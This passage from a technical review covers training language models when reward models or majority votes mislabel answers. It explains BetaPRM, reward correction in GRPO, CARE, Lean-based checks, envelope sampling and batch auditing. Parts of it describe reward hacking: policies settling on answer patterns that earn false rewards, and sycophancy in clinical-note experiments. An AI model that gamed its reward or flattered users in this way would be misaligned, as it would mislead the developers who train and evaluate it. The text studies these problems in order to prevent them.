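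A developer can set a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty so that the filter doesn't remove nearly all the hard questions. This preserves the mix of questions but leaves a higher error rate on the hard ones. The discarded questions are good candidates for expert labels.

### Reward models that report their own reliability

BetaPRM, the process reward model from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, gives each step a mean chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is large when the prediction is reliable. The standard deviation of its estimate is

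√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

Suppose one step has μ = 0.80 and κ = 4, and another has μ = 0.75 and κ = 99. Their standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.04. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives 0.62 and 0.71, so the second step now ranks higher.

Li and colleagues also use these estimates to decide when to stop sampling. They draw a small batch of candidates and calculate a range of plausible scores for each. If the leading candidate's lowest plausible score is above every other candidate's highest, they stop. Otherwise they take a strong competing candidate, cut it off at a weak or uncertain step, and sample new endings from there. Compared with always drawing 16 candidates, this method used up to 33.6% fewer tokens and improved accuracy.

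The same test could filter a training batch by keeping only questions with a clear leader. This use is untested, because the experiments covered only selection on visual mathematics problems. The reliability estimate also comes from the same Monte Carlo labels as the score, so BetaPRM can give a wrong step a high score and rate that score as reliable if completers usually repair the error.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

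In reinforcement learning, a developer can leave the labels alone and adjust the rewards. Suppose the reward model accepts wrong answers at rate f and rejects correct ones at rate m. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − f) / (1 − f − m).

For AceMath-7B-RM, f is 0.020 and m is 0.392, so an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.98/0.588, or 1.67, and a rejected one gets −0.02/0.588, or −0.03. The reward model accepts 60.8% of correct answers, so their average reward is now 1. The average for wrong answers is 0, though any individual reward may still be wrong.

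The correction changes training less than this suggests. The main experiments used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average cancels the shift, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/0.588, or about 1.7. This gives the rewards more weight relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change the order of the answers. A developer could get much the same effect by lowering the weight of the penalty.

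In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels even this change. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without scoring errors.

With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath gained the most, rising from 52.5% to 59.2%, and the other three combinations gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On code, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

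With GRPO, the full correction added 2.7 points with one reward model and 2.8 with the other, but chance alone may produce differences this large. In the same experiments, a version that rescaled the rewards but kept the ordinary standard deviation should have behaved like uncorrected GRPO, yet it scored 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other.

The developer also has to know the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues used 1,494 labelled answers to estimate 1 − f − m for AceMath, and by their bound the estimate is accurate only to within about 18% at 95% confidence. According to Gupta and Joshi, a related correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier.

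### Why the correction fails on the model's own mistakes

The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that the reward model always accepts the working that leads to the wrong answer, 398, and always rejects solutions that reach the correct answer, 408. Rescaling with AceMath's average rates then widens the gap between their rewards from 1 to 1.7, which makes the error worse.

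Zhu and Kang tested this case by replacing half of the labels with the policy's own wrong answers. They tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including one that corrects for known error rates. None did clearly better than plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct labels. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction failed even with the true error rates. In their review, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for such errors.

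Best-of-N picks are also the policy's own answers, so an average error rate is a weak basis for correcting them.

### True labels for a chosen fifth of the questions

If a developer can get true labels for only some questions, those labels are worth more on questions that the policy sometimes answers correctly. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures the value of a label by how much it would change the GRPO advantages. In the multiplication example, the reward model's label, 398, gives the four candidates advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The true label, 408, would give −1, 1, 1 and −1, and the distance between the two lists is 3.55. If no candidate had been correct, the true label would give every candidate an advantage of 0, and the distance would be only 2.

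This distance depends on the true label, so the developer cannot calculate it before paying for the label. The paper's method, CARE, predicts the distance during training with two small classifiers that use the policy's internal states, the lengths of its answers and how much its answers agree.

1. The first classifier estimates whether the majority-vote label is correct. CARE keeps the most reliable labels and reduces their influence according to the remaining doubt.
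2. The second classifier ranks the other questions by how much a true label would change training.
3. The highest-ranked questions receive true labels, up to 20% of all questions.
4. CARE drops the rest.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
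| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

For the largest model, CARE closed 88% of the gap between training on vote labels and training on true labels, while giving true labels to randomly chosen questions closed none of it. Much of CARE's benefit seems to come from dropping questions. The random method also gave better results when trained only on its questions with true labels. Dropping questions cut the time per training step by 21%.

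### Proofs and tools

Some questions allow an automatic check on a proposed answer even without an answer key. In JURY-RL, a majority vote proposes the answer, a language model translates the problem and answer into a formal statement, and a prover looks for a proof that Lean accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for one trained on true answers. Only 84.5% of the checked answers were right, because Lean confirms that the formal statement is true but does not check whether it matches the original problem.

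*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools such as code execution to check solutions. Only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed were correct. Giving passing solutions more weight in a majority vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, whereas discarding every solution that failed made results worse. A weak check can help in this way if passing it raises the odds that a solution is correct. For example, if 15% of all candidates are correct but 30% of those that pass are, a pass multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Most passing solutions are still wrong, so a strict filter would keep many wrong solutions, and it would also discard some correct ones.

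CARE, JURY-RL and the tool check were all tested on majority-vote labels, so we can only infer that they would help with reward-model labels. A true label or a proof corrects a wrong answer whichever method proposed it, so some of the benefit should carry over. CARE's classifiers might transfer less well, because they rely partly on how much the candidates agree, and a best-of-N winner may be the only candidate with its answer.

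Occasional outside checks may also not be enough once the policy has found an answer pattern that earns false rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a perfect checker on every tenth training step turned a lasting plateau into a temporary one, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the pattern.

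### Labelling the answers that selection favours

Expert labels can also correct the reward model before anyone selects or trains with it. Labeling a random sample of the policy's answers may miss the rare ones that the reward model overrates. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, therefore first train a trial policy against the uncorrected reward model. They then sample from the trial policy, giving extra weight to its rarer answers, and have experts label the sample. They call this method envelope sampling.

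Their theory includes a simple case in which the policy writes a bad answer with probability ε, spread evenly over K different bad answers, and the reward model overrates all of them. Labelling an answer corrects the reward model's score for that answer only. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, about 20,000 labels from envelope sampling are enough to correct the scores of all the bad answers with 95% probability. Even 180,000 labels on the original policy's answers would leave some bad answers overrated, and strong optimisation would then concentrate on those.

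In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with ordinary samples did not remove the reward hacking, while envelope sampling reduced it. For best-of-N, an easy way to approximate envelope sampling is to label the winners from a large N, since selection favours these answers. These labels would not cover patterns that appear only after training.

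### Auditing a batch before training

An audit estimates how many of the selected answers are wrong while the developer can still drop or relabel them.

1. Fix the reward model, N and any filters, then select the whole batch.
2. Divide the questions by difficulty, using known pass rates or how far the candidates agree.
3. Draw a random sample of picks from each group. Add a separate sample of the highest-scoring picks, where overrated answers are most likely to appear.
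4. Have experts check each full solution without seeing its score. A language-model judge is a poor substitute, as Rao and colleagues' recheck showed.
5. Calculate the share of wrong picks in each group, and look for wording or layout that the wrong picks have in common.
6. Drop, relabel or reselect the groups with too many errors. After any change to the rules, audit a fresh sample.

To estimate a rate q to within d, at 95% confidence, the number of labelled answers needed is about

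n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / d².

Estimating a false-positive rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points requires a sample of 457 wrong answers, since only wrong answers can be false positives. If half the candidates are wrong, experts have to label about 914 random candidates to find that many.

Plain best-of-N has no acceptance threshold, so the developer estimates the share of picks that are wrong. If that share is about 5%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes 457 picks. If it is about 30%, the same margin takes 2,017 picks, and a margin of 5 points takes 323. Each difficulty group that needs its own estimate needs its own sample of this size.

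Zhu and Kang checked 100 verdicts from the language-model judge they used to clean their data and found no mistakes, which shows only that the judge's error rate was probably below 3%. They had revised the judge's instructions after earlier checks, and drew a new sample each time so that the final estimate would not come from examples they had already used to improve the judge.
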